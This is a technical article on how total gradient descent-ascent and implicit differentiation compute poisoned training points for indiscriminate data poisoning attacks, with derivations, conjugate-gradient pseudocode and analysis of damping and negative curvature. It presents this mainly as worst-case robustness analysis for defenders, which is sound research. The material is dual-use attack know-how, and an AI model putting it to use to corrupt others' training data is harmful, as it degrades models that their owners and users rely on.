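# Total gradient descent-ascent and implicit differentiation in data poisoning attacks

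## Data poisoning as a nested optimisation problem

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds or alters some of the examples from which a machine learning model learns, so that the trained model makes mistakes it would not otherwise have made. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, contrast this with evasion, where the attacker leaves training alone and alters an input to a model already in use. Training data is vulnerable because much of it comes from outside. Dataset builders collect material from anonymous and unverified sources on the web, as Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) point out in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, and spam filters and chatbots may learn from whatever people send them.

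The harm from a given number of bad examples depends heavily on which examples they are. Total gradient descent-ascent (TGDA) is a method for computing harmful ones. The algorithm dates from the 1970s and solves a certain kind of two-player game. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) applied it to image classifiers.

*Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey by Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), defines the three kinds of poisoning that researchers distinguish. An indiscriminate attack lowers the model's accuracy on test data in general. A targeted attack makes the model misclassify one or a few chosen examples and leaves its other behaviour intact. A backdoor attack trains the model to assign any input containing a particular pattern, the trigger, to a class the attacker has chosen. Lu and colleagues use TGDA for indiscriminate attacks, which other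 papers call untargeted or availability attacks.

### What the attacker knows and can do

Lu and colleagues study what they call a training-only attack, in which the attacker knows the clean training data, the model and the training procedure but cannot see the test set. They reject the stronger assumption that the attacker also has the test data, which is often proprietary. They also exclude weaker attackers who have only the training data, because their attacks barely affect deep networks.

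Papers define "perfect knowledge" differently. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) uses the term for an attacker who knows the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the trained weights. The test set is not on that list, so this attacker is close to the training-only attacker of Lu and colleagues, who reserve "perfect knowledge" for an attacker who has the test set.

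The attacker can only add points to the training set. If the clean training set has N examples, the attacker adds εN poisoned points, where ε is the poisoning fraction. Because ε is a fraction of the clean data rather than of the mixture, poisoned points make up half of the training data at ε = 100%. The distinction matters little when ε is small. In Lu and colleagues' experiments on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the training set has 42,000 images and ε is 3% by default, which gives 1,260 poisoned points.

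The attacker cannot change the clean examples, since that would require breaching the defender's database. Work on "unlearnable examples" does assume that someone can perturb the training set, often all of it, usually to stop others from training on the data. Its accuracy drops can be far larger, but they are not comparable with results for attacks that add a few per cent of points.

The attack also does not optimise the labels. Lu and colleagues keep each image's original label and change only the image. Muñoz-González and colleagues start from a training example with a changed label and hold that label fixed. Both optimise only feature values, such as pixel intensities, which can change by small amounts, as a gradient method requires.

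An attacker without the test set has to measure damage on other data. Lu and colleagues split the clean training data, 70% for training and 30% for validation, and optimise the poisoned points against the validation part. The aim is still to do damage on test data, and Muñoz-González and colleagues warn that validation error gives a biased estimate of that damage because the attacker has tuned the points to the validation set. *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026), which uses a poisoning task to try out a solver, likewise optimises validation error and then reports error on a separate test set.

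Few real attackers would know this much. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, conceded that it is generally unrealistic to assume the attacker knows the training data, but defended the assumption as a worst-case analysis. Worst-case analysis is also the main reason for defenders to compute such attacks. A team that trains a model has the data, the architecture and the training procedure, so it can attack its own model and measure how much a given number of poisoned points could reduce accuracy, with and without a defence.

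The resulting figure is a worst case only in terms of what the attacker knows. Muñoz-González and colleagues write that the perfect-knowledge setting gives upper bounds on the degradation, which would be true if the attacker could find the best possible poisoned points. But gradient ascent finds a local maximum at best, and another set of points might do more harm, so the drop it produces is a lower bound on the true worst case. Closing the gap is hard even for simple models. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt, 2026) applies a global solver to the problem for eight two-class datasets. The reformulation gave much tighter bounds on the damage within the time limit, but proving that an attack is the best possible remained difficult.

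### Two problems, one inside the other

Let w stand for the model's weights and x for the features of all the poisoned points together. Let L(D, w) be the loss of a model with weights w on a dataset D. For classifiers this is usually the cross-entropy, which grows as the model gives less probability to the correct class. The attacker's task is then

$$
\max_{x}\; \ell = L(D_{\text{val}},\, w^*)
\quad\text{subject to}\quad
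w^* \in \arg\min_{w}\; f(x, w) = L(D_{\text{train}} \cup D_{\text{poison}},\, w).
$$

The outer problem is to choose poisoned points x so that the trained model performs badly on clean validation data. The inner problem is ordinary training, which holds x fixed and finds weights w* that make the training loss f small. Evaluating any candidate x requires solving the inner problem first. This nested structure is called bilevel optimisation. Hyperparameter tuning has the same structure, with settings such as regularisation strength in place of x, and poisoning research has borrowed several of its methods.

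The attacker is interested in accuracy but maximises a loss instead, because accuracy changes in jumps. A small change to a weight usually flips no predictions, so accuracy lacks the useful gradient that the loss provides.

Lu and colleagues describe the arrangement as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The attacker leads by committing to x. The defender then sees the resulting dataset, without knowing which points are poisoned, and responds by minimising f. The attacker's advantage is that it can predict this response. The order of moves is a modelling choice, and Lu and colleagues also consider a defender who moves first.

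The leader and follower have different losses, so the game need not be zero-sum. If both used the training loss f, the task would become maximising over x the minimum over w of f(x, w), which is easier to solve because x appears in f directly. However, an attacker could then increase f by adding points that are hard to fit, even if the model still classified clean data well. Lu and colleagues therefore keep the two losses separate in their main attack.

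The gradient of a function is the list of its slopes, one for each variable. It points in the direction of steepest increase, so training steps against it (gradient descent) and an attacker who wants to raise a loss steps along it (gradient ascent). The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives, here of the training loss with respect to the weights. It measures how each slope changes as each weight moves. A large value in some direction means that the loss curves sharply there. If the value is near zero at a minimum, the weights can move a long way in that direction with little change in the loss.

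The notation w* implies that each x determines a single set of trained weights. This is true for some models, such as the logistic regression that Costa and colleagues treat, which has a penalty λ‖β‖² on its coefficients β. The eigenvalues of its Hessian are all at least 2λ, so the loss is strongly convex and has a single minimum. But a neural network's loss has many minima. The random starting weights affect which one training approaches, and training usually stops slightly before reaching it. In practice, w* means the weights that a particular training run produces, and one of the main differences between methods is how far their derivations remain valid under this definition.

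### Why ordinary gradient ascent stands still

Simple gradient descent-ascent alternates a gradient ascent step on x to raise ℓ with a gradient descent step on w to lower f. Lu and colleagues note that it cannot be applied directly to data poisoning because the validation loss ℓ = L(D_val, w) contains the validation examples and the weights but not the poisoned points x. With the weights held at their current values, the gradient of ℓ with respect to x is exactly zero, so the ascent step leaves the poisoned points unchanged and the model keeps training on the points the attacker began with.

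In a toy example, the model is a single number w, and training sets w to the average of the training values, which minimises the sum of squared distances to them. The training set has nine clean values that average zero and one poisoned value x, so training gives w* = x/10. The validation set is the single value 0, with loss ½w². At x = 5, the trained weight is 0.5 and the validation loss is 0.125. If w stays fixed at 0.5, changing x has no effect on the loss, so the slope with respect to x is zero. But if the model is retrained with x = 6, w* becomes 0.6 and the loss rises to 0.18. The true slope at x = 5 is 0.05, all of it due to the effect of x on the trained weight.

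The chain rule splits that slope into two factors:

$$
\frac{d\ell}{dx} \;=\; \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w^*}\cdot\frac{d w^*}{dx}.
$$

In the toy model, the two factors are 0.5 and 1/10. The first is easy to compute for any network because it takes only an ordinary backward pass on the validation data. The second, the response of the trained weights to the poisoned points, is hard to compute. The total gradient is the derivative that accounts for this response.

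The loss in this example, x²/200, grows without limit as x moves away from zero, so the problem has no solution unless we bound x. Real attacks can have the same difficulty. Biggio and colleagues encountered it with linear support vector machines and confined their attack points to a box. Costa and colleagues keep every feature between 0 and 1.

One could measure the response by slightly changing one pixel of one poisoned point, retraining, and recording the change in validation loss. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a single gradient for 1,260 poisoned points would require 987,840 retrainings.

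Muñoz-González and colleagues mention an exception to the zero gradient. A support vector machine with a nonlinear kernel stores some of its training points and uses them to make predictions, so a poisoned point among them enters the validation loss directly. The exception doesn't apply to logistic regression or ordinary neural networks, which keep only their weights.

Implicit differentiation and unrolling can both compute how the trained weights respond to a change in the poisoned data x without retraining the model for each change. At a minimum of the training loss f, the gradient with respect to the weights is zero, and implicit differentiation works out how the weights must shift to keep it zero when x changes. Unrolling records a fixed sequence of training steps and differentiates back through them. Total gradient descent-ascent (TGDA) uses implicit differentiation, solving a linear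 system in the Hessian of f at the current weights.

### From support vector machines to neural networks

The first indiscriminate attacks, in 2006, were heuristics against particular security systems. According to Cinà and colleagues, researchers first wrote the problem in bilevel form in 2012. That year, Biggio and colleagues published their gradient attack on support vector machines, classifiers that separate two classes with the widest possible margin. The solution of a support vector machine satisfies a set of equations that must still hold when an attack point moves slightly, so differentiating them gives a closed-form expression for how the solution changes. In the runs shown in their paper, on tasks of telling two digits apart with 100 training images, a single optimised point raised the error several times over.

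Work over the next few years extended the idea to logistic regression and feature selection methods, nearly always with convex losses, for which the inner problem can be solved exactly. This approach is harder to apply to neural networks because their training rarely ends at a precise minimum, and storing a Hessian takes memory that grows with the square of the number of weights. Muñoz-González and colleagues addressed these problems in 2017 with the back-gradient method, a form of unrolling that truncates training to a set number of steps and runs them in reverse to recover the earlier weights. Goldblum and colleagues describe it as applied only to a single-layer network, although the 2017 paper also reports a proof of concept on a convolutional network. The method optimised one poisoned point at a time, on small training sets.

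In a 2022 survey, Cinà and colleagues still considered it unclear whether indiscriminate attacks could seriously harm deep networks in practical settings. Because the bilevel problem is computationally demanding, faster heuristics also remained attractive, as *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (2025) observes. Lu and colleagues returned to implicit differentiation and applied it to neural networks, using full datasets and generating all the poisoned points together. Their formulation has since become a test case for general-purpose solvers. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026) uses both the formulation and the published TGDA code.

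## The total gradient and the derivative it avoids

Implicit differentiation computes dw*/dx, the response of the trained weights to the poisoned points, using the fact that the gradient of the training loss f is zero at a minimum. It needs only the derivatives of f at that minimum, regardless of the path training took to get there.

### From a zero gradient to the total gradient

Suppose the model has p weights and the poisoned points have m coordinates in total, counting every feature of every point. For each x near the current one, the trained weights satisfy

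$$
\nabla_w f(x,\, w^*(x)) = 0.
$$

These are p equations, one per weight. They hold for every nearby x, so the left-hand side stays at zero as x changes, and its derivative with respect to x is zero too. The poisoned data enters twice, once directly and once through the weights, so differentiating gives two terms:

$$
\nabla_{wx} f \;+\; \nabla_{ww} f \,\frac{dw^*}{dx} = 0.
$$

Here ∇_ww f is the Hessian, with p rows and p columns. The mixed derivative ∇_wx f has p rows and m columns, and each entry measures how the slope for one weight changes when one poisoned coordinate changes. If the Hessian has an inverse, we can solve for the response of the weights:

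$$
\frac{dw^*}{dx} = -\,(\nabla_{ww} f)^{-1}\, \nabla_{wx} f.
$$

The mixed derivative measures how a change in the data changes the loss gradient with respect to the weights, and the inverse Hessian determines how far the weights must move in response to bring that gradient back to zero. They move only a little in directions where the loss curves steeply and a long way in flat directions.

The last step is to put this into the chain rule for the validation loss ℓ. Writing ∇_xw f for the transpose of ∇_wx f, and using the fact that the Hessian is symmetric, we get the total gradient:

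$$
D_x \ell \;=\; \nabla_x \ell \;-\; \nabla_{xw} f \,(\nabla_{ww} f)^{-1}\, \nabla_w \ell .
$$

Lorraine, Vicol and Duvenaud (2019), in *Optimizing Millions of Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation*, call the two terms the direct and the indirect gradient. In data poisoning the direct gradient ∇_x ℓ is zero, as it was for simple gradient ascent, so Lu and colleagues drop it from their update. The direct gradient is often zero in hyperparameter tuning too. A weight-decay penalty, for instance, appears in the training loss but not in the validation loss, so it can affect the validation loss only by changing the weights. Lorraine and colleagues call such problems "pure-response". In the zero-sum version of poisoning, where attacker and defender share the loss f, the indirect gradient vanishes instead, because ∇_w ℓ is the same as ∇_w f, which is zero at the minimum. The attacker can then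 follow ∇_x f.

The formula gives the right answer for the model that averages ten training values, one of them poisoned. With f as half the sum of squared distances, the Hessian is 10 and the mixed derivative is −1, so the trained weight changes at 1/10 the rate of the poisoned value x. At x = 5, the slope of the validation loss with respect to the weight is 0.5, so the total gradient is 0.5 × 1/10 = 0.05, as before.

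### An example with two weights

An example with one poisoned coordinate x and two weights shows how much depends on the Hessian. Let

$$
f = \tfrac{1}{2}\, w^\top A w - x\,(w_1 + w_2), \qquad
A = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad
\ell = w_1 + w_2 .
$$

The training loss is a bowl that curves a hundred times as sharply along w₁ as along w₂, and x shifts both components of its gradient equally. Setting the gradient to zero gives 10w₁ = x and 0.1w₂ = x, so the trained weights are w* = (0.1x, 10x). The validation loss after training is 10.1x, so its true slope is 10.1 for every x.

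In the formula, the Hessian is A, the mixed derivative is (−1, −1) and ∇_w ℓ is (1, 1). The inverse of A times (1, 1) is (0.1, 10). Multiplying this by the mixed derivative and changing the sign gives 0.1 + 10 = 10.1.

Almost all of this comes from w₂, the weight along which the loss is nearly flat. Overestimating the small curvature as 0.2 instead of 0.1 would cut the total gradient to 5.1. The same error of 0.1 in the large curvature would change it by about 0.001. This matters for neural networks because, as *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* notes, their training problems are often ill-conditioned, meaning that curvature differs greatly between directions.

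### When the derivation holds

The derivation requires that the training loss has continuous second derivatives, that its gradient is zero at the current weights, and that its Hessian is invertible there. The implicit function theorem then guarantees a function w*(x), defined near the current x, that equals the current weights at the current x and keeps the gradient at zero as x changes.

The guarantee is local, which helps with networks in one respect, because the theorem concerns only the current minimum and a network's many other minima don't affect the calculation. Those other minima matter again when the model is retrained. Lu and colleagues test the finished poisoned points on a model trained from scratch, which may approach a different minimum from the one the gradient was tracking, and the total gradient contains no information about such a jump.

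If the Hessian has no inverse, the response of the weights may not exist. In the two-weight example, changing the curvature from 0.1 to zero makes the training loss fall without limit as w₂ moves, for any nonzero x. Networks can have directions with zero or negative curvature, which is one reason to use damping, the addition of a small multiple of the identity to the Hessian.

Kinks in the loss cause a different failure. The hinge loss of a support vector machine consists of two straight pieces, so its second derivative is zero almost everywhere and doesn't reflect how close a training point is to the kink. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) reports that the resulting gradient is a poor guide and that ascent can easily get stuck. The usual remedy is to compute the derivatives from a smooth approximation to the hinge. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding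 Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, tested this on a classifier of handwritten 1s and 7s. They predicted how removing a training image would change the loss on a test image, then retrained without that image to measure the actual change. The unsmoothed derivatives considerably overestimated the changes. Predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.95 with a close approximation to the hinge and 0.91 with a much looser one.

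Constraints on the weights also invalidate the derivation. *Model-Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks against ITS Applications with Provable Convergence* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies models for intelligent transportation systems (ITS), which often must satisfy physical limits. For example, a model that predicts the queue at a traffic signal must account for the minimum and maximum length of the green phase. When a constraint is binding at the solution, the gradient there need not be zero. The solution usually still changes continuously with the data, but it can have a corner where no derivative exists.

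In Wang and colleagues' illustration, the inner problem is to find the smallest y with y ≥ x and y ≥ −x, so the solution is |x|. The attacker starts at x = 0 and wants to increase x + 2y, which equals x + 2|x|. This objective has no gradient at 0, but it has one-sided derivatives. It rises by 3 per unit moved to the right and by 1 per unit moved to the left, so the attacker should move right. Wang and colleagues compute these one-sided derivatives, or semi-derivatives, by solving a small quadratic problem built from the loss and constraints near the current solution. Their attack alters existing training data to steer a model towards chosen parameters. Their theory covers convex models, so it extends the mathematics of the total gradient but does not extend TGDA to constrained neural networks.

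### One linear system instead of 784,000

The indirect gradient is the product of an m × p matrix, the inverse of a p × p matrix and a vector of length p. The result is the same whichever multiplication comes first, but the amount of computation differs. For example, p = 1,000,000 and m = 784,000 for a model with one million weights and 1,000 poisoned images of 784 pixels each.

| Quantity | Entries | Memory at 4 bytes per entry |
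|---|---|---|
| Hessian, ∇_ww f | 1,000,000,000,000 | 4 TB |
| Mixed derivative, ∇_xw f | 784,000,000,000 | 3.1 TB |
| Response of the weights, dw*/dx | 784,000,000,000 | 3.1 TB |
| Gradient of validation loss, ∇_w ℓ | 1,000,000 | 4 MB |
| Total gradient, D_x ℓ | 784,000 | 3.1 MB |

Combining the inverse Hessian with the mixed derivative first produces dw*/dx. This matrix has one column for each of the 784,000 poisoned pixels, and computing each column requires solving a separate linear system in the Hessian. If each system took one second to solve, a single gradient would take about nine days.

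The alternative is to combine the inverse Hessian with the validation gradient first. That means solving one system for a vector v of length p and then multiplying by the mixed derivative:

$$
(\nabla_{ww} f)\, v = \nabla_w \ell, \qquad D_x \ell = -\,\nabla_{xw} f\, v .
$$

The multiplication can also be done without storing the mixed derivative as a matrix. With v held constant, the dot product of v and ∇_w f(x, w) is a single number that depends on x. Its gradient with respect to x is ∇_xw f · v, which automatic differentiation computes with another backward pass. Solving for v likewise needs only Hessian-vector products. Lorraine and colleagues therefore estimate memory use on the order of p + m, whereas storing dw*/dx would take p × m.

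Each entry of v measures how much a push on the corresponding weight during training would harm the finished model. If a small force on weight j makes training end where the slope for that weight equals a small number c instead of zero, the validation loss after training changes by c times the j-th entry of v. The second multiplication combines these entries with how strongly each poisoned pixel pushes on each weight, and adds up the harm.

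In the two-weight example, v is (0.1, 10), which equals dw*/dx because x and the validation loss involve the weights in the same combination. The two generally differ, and v has the same number of entries however many poisoned points there are.

The same choice arises whenever a program differentiates through a solver. *Automating Steady and Unsteady Adjoints* (2023) describes the forward order, which carries the effect of each input through the calculation and needs one linear solve per input. *Efficient and Modular Implicit Differentiation* (2021) describes the reverse order, which starts from the output and needs one solve per output. The result of that solve can be reused for derivatives with respect to other variables. Data poisoning has hundreds of thousands of inputs and one output, the validation loss, so the reverse order needs far fewer solves.

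Reusing v is useful here because each poisoned point appears in only one term of the training loss. Once v is known, the gradient for each image depends on v and that image's own loss, so the attacker can process all the images together. Lu and colleagues also make the poisoned points the output of a neural network with parameters θ. By the chain rule, passing D_x ℓ backwards through that network gives the total gradient for θ without another solve.

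### Earlier attacks with the same formula

Biggio and colleagues reached their 2012 gradient by the same reasoning, although their equations look different. They start from the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which extend the zero-gradient condition to problems with constraints. A support vector machine gives every training point a coefficient α between 0 and a fixed cap. Each point whose coefficient lies strictly between those limits is on the margin, which gives one equation per point. Another equation balances the coefficients of the two classes. Differentiating these equations gives a linear system whose unknowns are the changes in the coefficients and in the classifier's offset. With 100 training images, the system has about a hundred rows at most, so it is easy to invert directly.

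Because the unknowns are coefficients instead of weights, the attack point is part of the classifier and the direct gradient no longer vanishes. For the same reason, the whole gradient has the attack point's coefficient as a factor. If that coefficient falls to zero, the point has no influence on the model and the search stops. The derivation is valid only while no training point changes status, for example by leaving the margin. When one does, the solution can have a corner of the kind that Wang and colleagues handle with one-sided derivatives.

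Koh and Liang derived the formula using influence functions from robust statistics, which describe how the trained weights change if one training point counts for slightly more in the loss. Moving a point amounts to taking weight away from its old position and adding it at the new one. For a small move, this gives the same product of mixed derivative, inverse Hessian and test gradient. They describe their attack as "mathematically equivalent" to that of Biggio and colleagues. They tried it on an image classifier in which they trained only the top layer, which makes the inner problem convex. For each of 591 test images, they chose and altered one of the 1,800 training images, and this changed the prediction on 335 of the test images.

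Published versions of the formula differ by a constant factor. If the training loss is an average over n examples, each poisoned point's mixed derivative should include a factor of 1/n. Koh and Liang leave it out of their main equation but include it when they discuss computation, and *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* omits it. Omitting it doesn't change the gradient's direction, but a step size copied from one paper to another could be wrong by a factor of n, which is 43,260 for the MNIST attack of Lu and colleagues.

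Lu and colleagues describe these methods as computing dw*/dx exactly, in contrast to TGDA. This is a fair description of the algebra, since the papers do write out the derivative, but Koh and Liang don't compute it in practice. They first solve for v, which they call s_test, and reuse it for every training point. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* also solves for v before looping over the poisoned points. Muñoz-González and colleagues also gave the equation for v in 2017, calling it a "trivial re-organization" of the terms. So the efficient order of multiplication was already in use for poisoning before TGDA.

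The attacks differ mainly in the weights at which they evaluate the formula. Koh and Liang retrain the model after every change to the training data, and *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* refits its model at each iteration, so both work at or near a minimum. TGDA takes a limited number of descent steps on the weights between updates to the poisoned points and uses the weights it has reached.

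### Using the formula before training has finished

Lu and colleagues write in the main text that TGDA avoids calculating dw*/dx, but in an appendix they write that it approximates the calculation. The main text is right that TGDA never forms the matrix dw*/dx. But D_x ℓ is the effect of that matrix on the validation loss, so computing it means computing the one combination of the matrix's entries that the attack needs. The appendix describes the method better, because the result is exact only if the linear solve is exact and the weights are at a minimum.

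At other weights, the formula gives the exact total gradient for a slightly different training problem. Suppose the current weights w_t leave a small gradient c = ∇_w f(x, w_t). Subtracting the linear function c · w from the training loss makes its gradient zero at w_t and leaves the Hessian and mixed derivative unchanged. The subtracted gradient c shrinks as training approaches a minimum, so the altered problem gets closer to the original.

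The effect of the tilt depends on the problem. It has no effect in the two-weight example, since the Hessian, the mixed derivative and the validation gradient are the same at all weights. It has a large effect in the averaging model, where the trained weight for x = 5 is 0.5. If training has only reached 0.3, the formula gives 0.03 instead of 0.05. At a weight of 0, where the clean model starts, the formula gives 0, so the poisoned point would not move until training on it had changed the weight.

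Muñoz-González and colleagues saw this as a reason not to use implicit differentiation on neural networks, since training one precisely enough for a correct gradient could take too much computation. TGDA uses an imprecise gradient and never trains the network to a precise minimum between updates. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* describes this as normal practice for neural networks, where methods evaluate the gradient at the current weights because exact training requires too much computation.

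Koh and Liang provide some evidence that the formula can still be useful under these conditions. They trained a convolutional network with 2,616 weights on a tenth of MNIST, and after 500,000 iterations it had not converged and its Hessian was not positive definite. They added damping, predicted how removing each of the 100 most influential training images would change the loss on a test image, and compared the predictions with the results of further training. The correlation was 0.86. This is encouraging, but the network was tiny, and the test removed images, whereas a poisoning attack changes their pixels. The correlation could also be high even if the predictions were all too large or all too small.

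Lu and colleagues cite later work that found influence functions inaccurate for neural networks. They raise this as a weakness of the influence attack, but it also applies to TGDA, since both rely on the same inverse Hessian. A check like Koh and Liang's would work for TGDA too. One could move the poisoned points a short distance along the total gradient, continue training from the current weights, and compare the change in validation loss with the change predicted from the gradient.

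## Solving the linear system with Hessian-vector products

Each time TGDA updates the poisoned points, it must solve (∇_ww f)v = ∇_w ℓ for v without storing the Hessian. Lu and colleagues use conjugate gradient (CG), an iterative method that uses the Hessian only in products with vectors. Automatic differentiation can compute each product with as much computation as a few ordinary gradients.

### The product without the matrix

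The number ∇_w f · v, which gave the mixed derivative times v, also gives the Hessian times v if the program differentiates it with respect to the weights instead of the poisoned points:

$$
(\nabla_{ww} f)\, v \;=\; \nabla_w \big( \nabla_w f \cdot v \big).
$$

In the two-weight example, the training gradient is (10w₁ − x, 0.1w₂ − x). Its dot product with v = (1, 1) is 10w₁ + 0.1w₂ − 2x. Differentiating this with respect to the weights gives Av = (10, 0.1) without forming the matrix A.

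The product measures how fast the training gradient changes as the weights move in the direction v. A second way to compute it is therefore to run the usual gradient calculation while tracking, at each operation, the rate of change in the direction v. In theory, this "forward-over-reverse" order takes roughly twice as much computation as one gradient, according to *Rod Flow* (2026), a study of the dynamics of gradient descent.

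*How to compute Hessian-vector products?* (Dagréou, Ablin and colleagues, ICLR Blogposts 2024) measures the time and memory these products take on ResNet-34 (an image classifier), a vision transformer and BERT. With compiled code in JAX, a Hessian-vector product took two to three times as long as a gradient. In PyTorch, which Lu and colleagues use, it took four to five times as long for the vision transformer and BERT, perhaps because the PyTorch functions were new and the benchmark could not compile them. A product used two to three times as much memory as a gradient.

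These figures are for one batch of data, and the time grows in proportion to the batch size. The MNIST attack trains on 43,260 images, so a product over all of them takes about 43 times as long as one over a batch of 1,000. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) gives this as the reason CG is often too slow for large models and training sets.

### Conjugate gradient step by step

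Let A be the Hessian, b the validation gradient ∇_w ℓ, and r = b − Av the residual for the current v. If A is positive definite, meaning that the loss curves upwards in every direction, the solution of Av = b also minimizes the quadratic ½vᵀAv − bᵀv. CG starts at v = 0 and minimizes this quadratic along one search direction p at each iteration. Any two different search directions satisfy pᵢᵀApⱼ = 0, which ensures that each step doesn't undo earlier progress.

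```
input: b, damping λ, tolerance τ, iteration limit K
v ← 0;  r ← b;  p ← b;  s ← rᵀr
repeat up to K times:
    q ← (Hessian times p) + λp       # one Hessian-vector product
    c ← pᵀq                          # this is pᵀAp
    if c ≤ 0: stop and report non-positive curvature
    a ← s / c
    v ← v + a·p
    r ← r − a·q
    s_new ← rᵀr
    if √s_new ≤ τ·‖b‖: stop, converged
    p ← r + (s_new / s)·p
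    s ← s_new
return v and the relative residual ‖r‖ / ‖b‖
```

Here p is the search direction, not the number of weights. Each iteration needs one Hessian-vector product, plus additions and dot products on vectors with one entry per weight. CG stores five of these vectors (b, v, r, p and q), which take about 20 MB for a million weights, on top of the memory for the Hessian-vector product.

The version in Dagréou and colleagues' article stops only when the residual is exactly zero. In exact arithmetic, that takes at most as many iterations as A has distinct eigenvalues. For a large network, that could mean a million iterations, and rounding errors would build up long before then, so a practical program needs a tolerance and an iteration limit.

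In the two-weight example, A is diag(10, 0.1) and b is (1, 1). The first search direction p is b, so pᵀAp is 10.1 and the step length is 2/10.1. This gives v = (0.198, 0.198) and a total gradient of 0.396, about 4% of the true value of 10.1. The second iteration reaches v = (0.1, 10), which gives the exact total gradient.

A solution can have a small residual and still be inaccurate. If the solver stopped at v = (0.1, 9), the residual would be (0, 0.1), only 7% of the length of b, but the total gradient would be 9.1, about 10% too small. A residual of 0.1 in the steep direction would change the total gradient by only 0.01. In general, the relative error in v can be as large as the relative residual times the condition number κ, the ratio of A's largest eigenvalue to its smallest, which is 100 in this example.

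### The number of iterations is not fixed

Lu and colleagues write that with CG "each step requires only linear time". This is correct if a step means one CG iteration, which takes time proportional to the number of weights, but it is easy to misread as a claim about the whole total gradient. In *FOSSIL*, a method for reweighting unbalanced training data, Cha, Lee and colleagues (2025) conclude from the linear time per iteration that "Hypergradient updates scale linearly with parameter dimension". That would follow only if the number of iterations were the same for every model.

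*Newton-type Methods for Minimax Optimization* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2020), whose implementation Lu and colleagues follow, gives the correct time for one TGDA step. It is proportional to the number of outer variables plus the product of the number of weights and the number of CG iterations. Memory use doesn't depend on the number of iterations. If a Hessian-vector product takes as long as three gradient computations, 10 iterations take about as long as 30 gradient computations, and 100 iterations take about as long as 300.

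The number of iterations needed depends on the condition number. For a positive definite A, the standard bound on the error after k iterations is

$$
\| v_k - v \|_A \;\le\; 2 \left( \frac{\sqrt{\kappa} - 1}{\sqrt{\kappa} + 1} \right)^{k} \| v_0 - v \|_A ,
\qquad \|e\|_A = \sqrt{e^\top A e}.
$$

The bound guarantees that the error falls by a factor of 1,000 after 38 iterations at κ = 100, about 380 at κ = 10,000 and about 3,800 at κ = 1,000,000. CG can need far fewer iterations when the eigenvalues form a few tight clusters, and the two-weight example needs only two because it has only two eigenvalues. But *The Hessian of tall-skinny networks is easy to invert* (Rahimi, 2026) describes the conditioning of deep networks as "notoriously poor", and a solver with a small fixed budget may stop far from the solution.

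Poor conditioning also slows TGDA's weight updates. Zhang and colleagues point out that these are still plain gradient steps, which make slow progress in flat directions. They propose using CG to take a Newton step on the weights instead, which takes a similar amount of computation and removes the dependence on conditioning near a solution. Their theory mainly covers games in which both players share one loss, which is not the case in the poisoning problem.

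### Damping changes the answer

Damping adds λ to every eigenvalue of A, which limits the condition number κ. If the largest eigenvalue is 10 and none is negative, λ = 0.001 keeps κ at or below about 10,000. Damping reduces the number of CG iterations, but CG solves a different system.

In the two-weight example, damping of 0.1 raises the curvatures to 10.1 and 0.2. The total gradient becomes 1/10.1 + 1/0.2 = 5.10, half the true value. More iterations cannot correct this error, because even the exact solution of the damped system gives 5.10.

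The direction of the total gradient matters more than its length, because the attacker chooses the step size. If one poisoned coordinate pushes only on w₁ and another only on w₂, the true total gradient is (0.1, 10). Damping of 0.1 gives (0.099, 5), which is half as long but points in almost the same direction. Damping of 1 gives (0.09, 0.91), about 5 degrees off, and one undamped CG iteration gives (0.198, 0.198), about 44 degrees off. In this example, even heavy damping changes the direction less than stopping CG too early. Damping can change the direction more in a network, which has curvatures of many sizes, because it shrinks the contribution of every direction whose curvature is well below λ.

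### When the loss curves downwards

CG assumes that A is positive definite, but the Hessian of a deep network usually has some negative eigenvalues. Changing the second curvature in the example from 0.1 to −0.1 turns the point with zero gradient into a saddle, where the training loss curves up along w₁ and down along w₂. The formula then gives 0.1 − 10 = −9.9.

This number correctly describes how the saddle moves as x changes, but training moves away from a saddle. If training starts from fixed weights and takes small gradient steps, a larger x pushes both weights up at every step, so the validation loss rises with x. The formula's ascent direction is therefore reversed, and an attacker who followed it would reduce the damage.

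The problem first becomes visible in the second CG iteration, where pᵀAp falls from 9.9 to about −0.42. A program that doesn't check the sign would continue to v = (0.1, −10) and report a residual of zero, because the residual only measures whether v solves the system, and this v does.

As *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* explains, the usual remedy is more damping. However, adding a small amount can make the problem worse. The table gives the exact total gradient for both versions of the example.

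| Damping λ | Second curvature 0.1 | Second curvature −0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.1 | −9.9 |
| 0.01 | 9.19 | −11.0 |
| 0.09 | 5.36 | −99.9 |
| 0.1 | 5.10 | no solution |
| 0.11 | 4.86 | 100.1 |
| 0.2 | 3.43 | 10.1 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.20 |

When λ is close to 0.1, it nearly cancels the negative curvature, so the result is very large and its sign depends on whether λ is slightly above or below 0.1. Damping has to exceed the size of the most negative eigenvalue by a clear margin. The Lanczos algorithm, which Dagréou and colleagues describe, can estimate that eigenvalue from Hessian-vector products alone.

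CG computes pᵀAp only along its search directions, so the value can be positive at every iteration even if the Hessian isn't positive definite. In the saddle example, stopping after one iteration would give a total gradient of 0.404, which has the right sign but contains almost no information about curvature. This may partly explain why CG with very few iterations can still be usable on networks.

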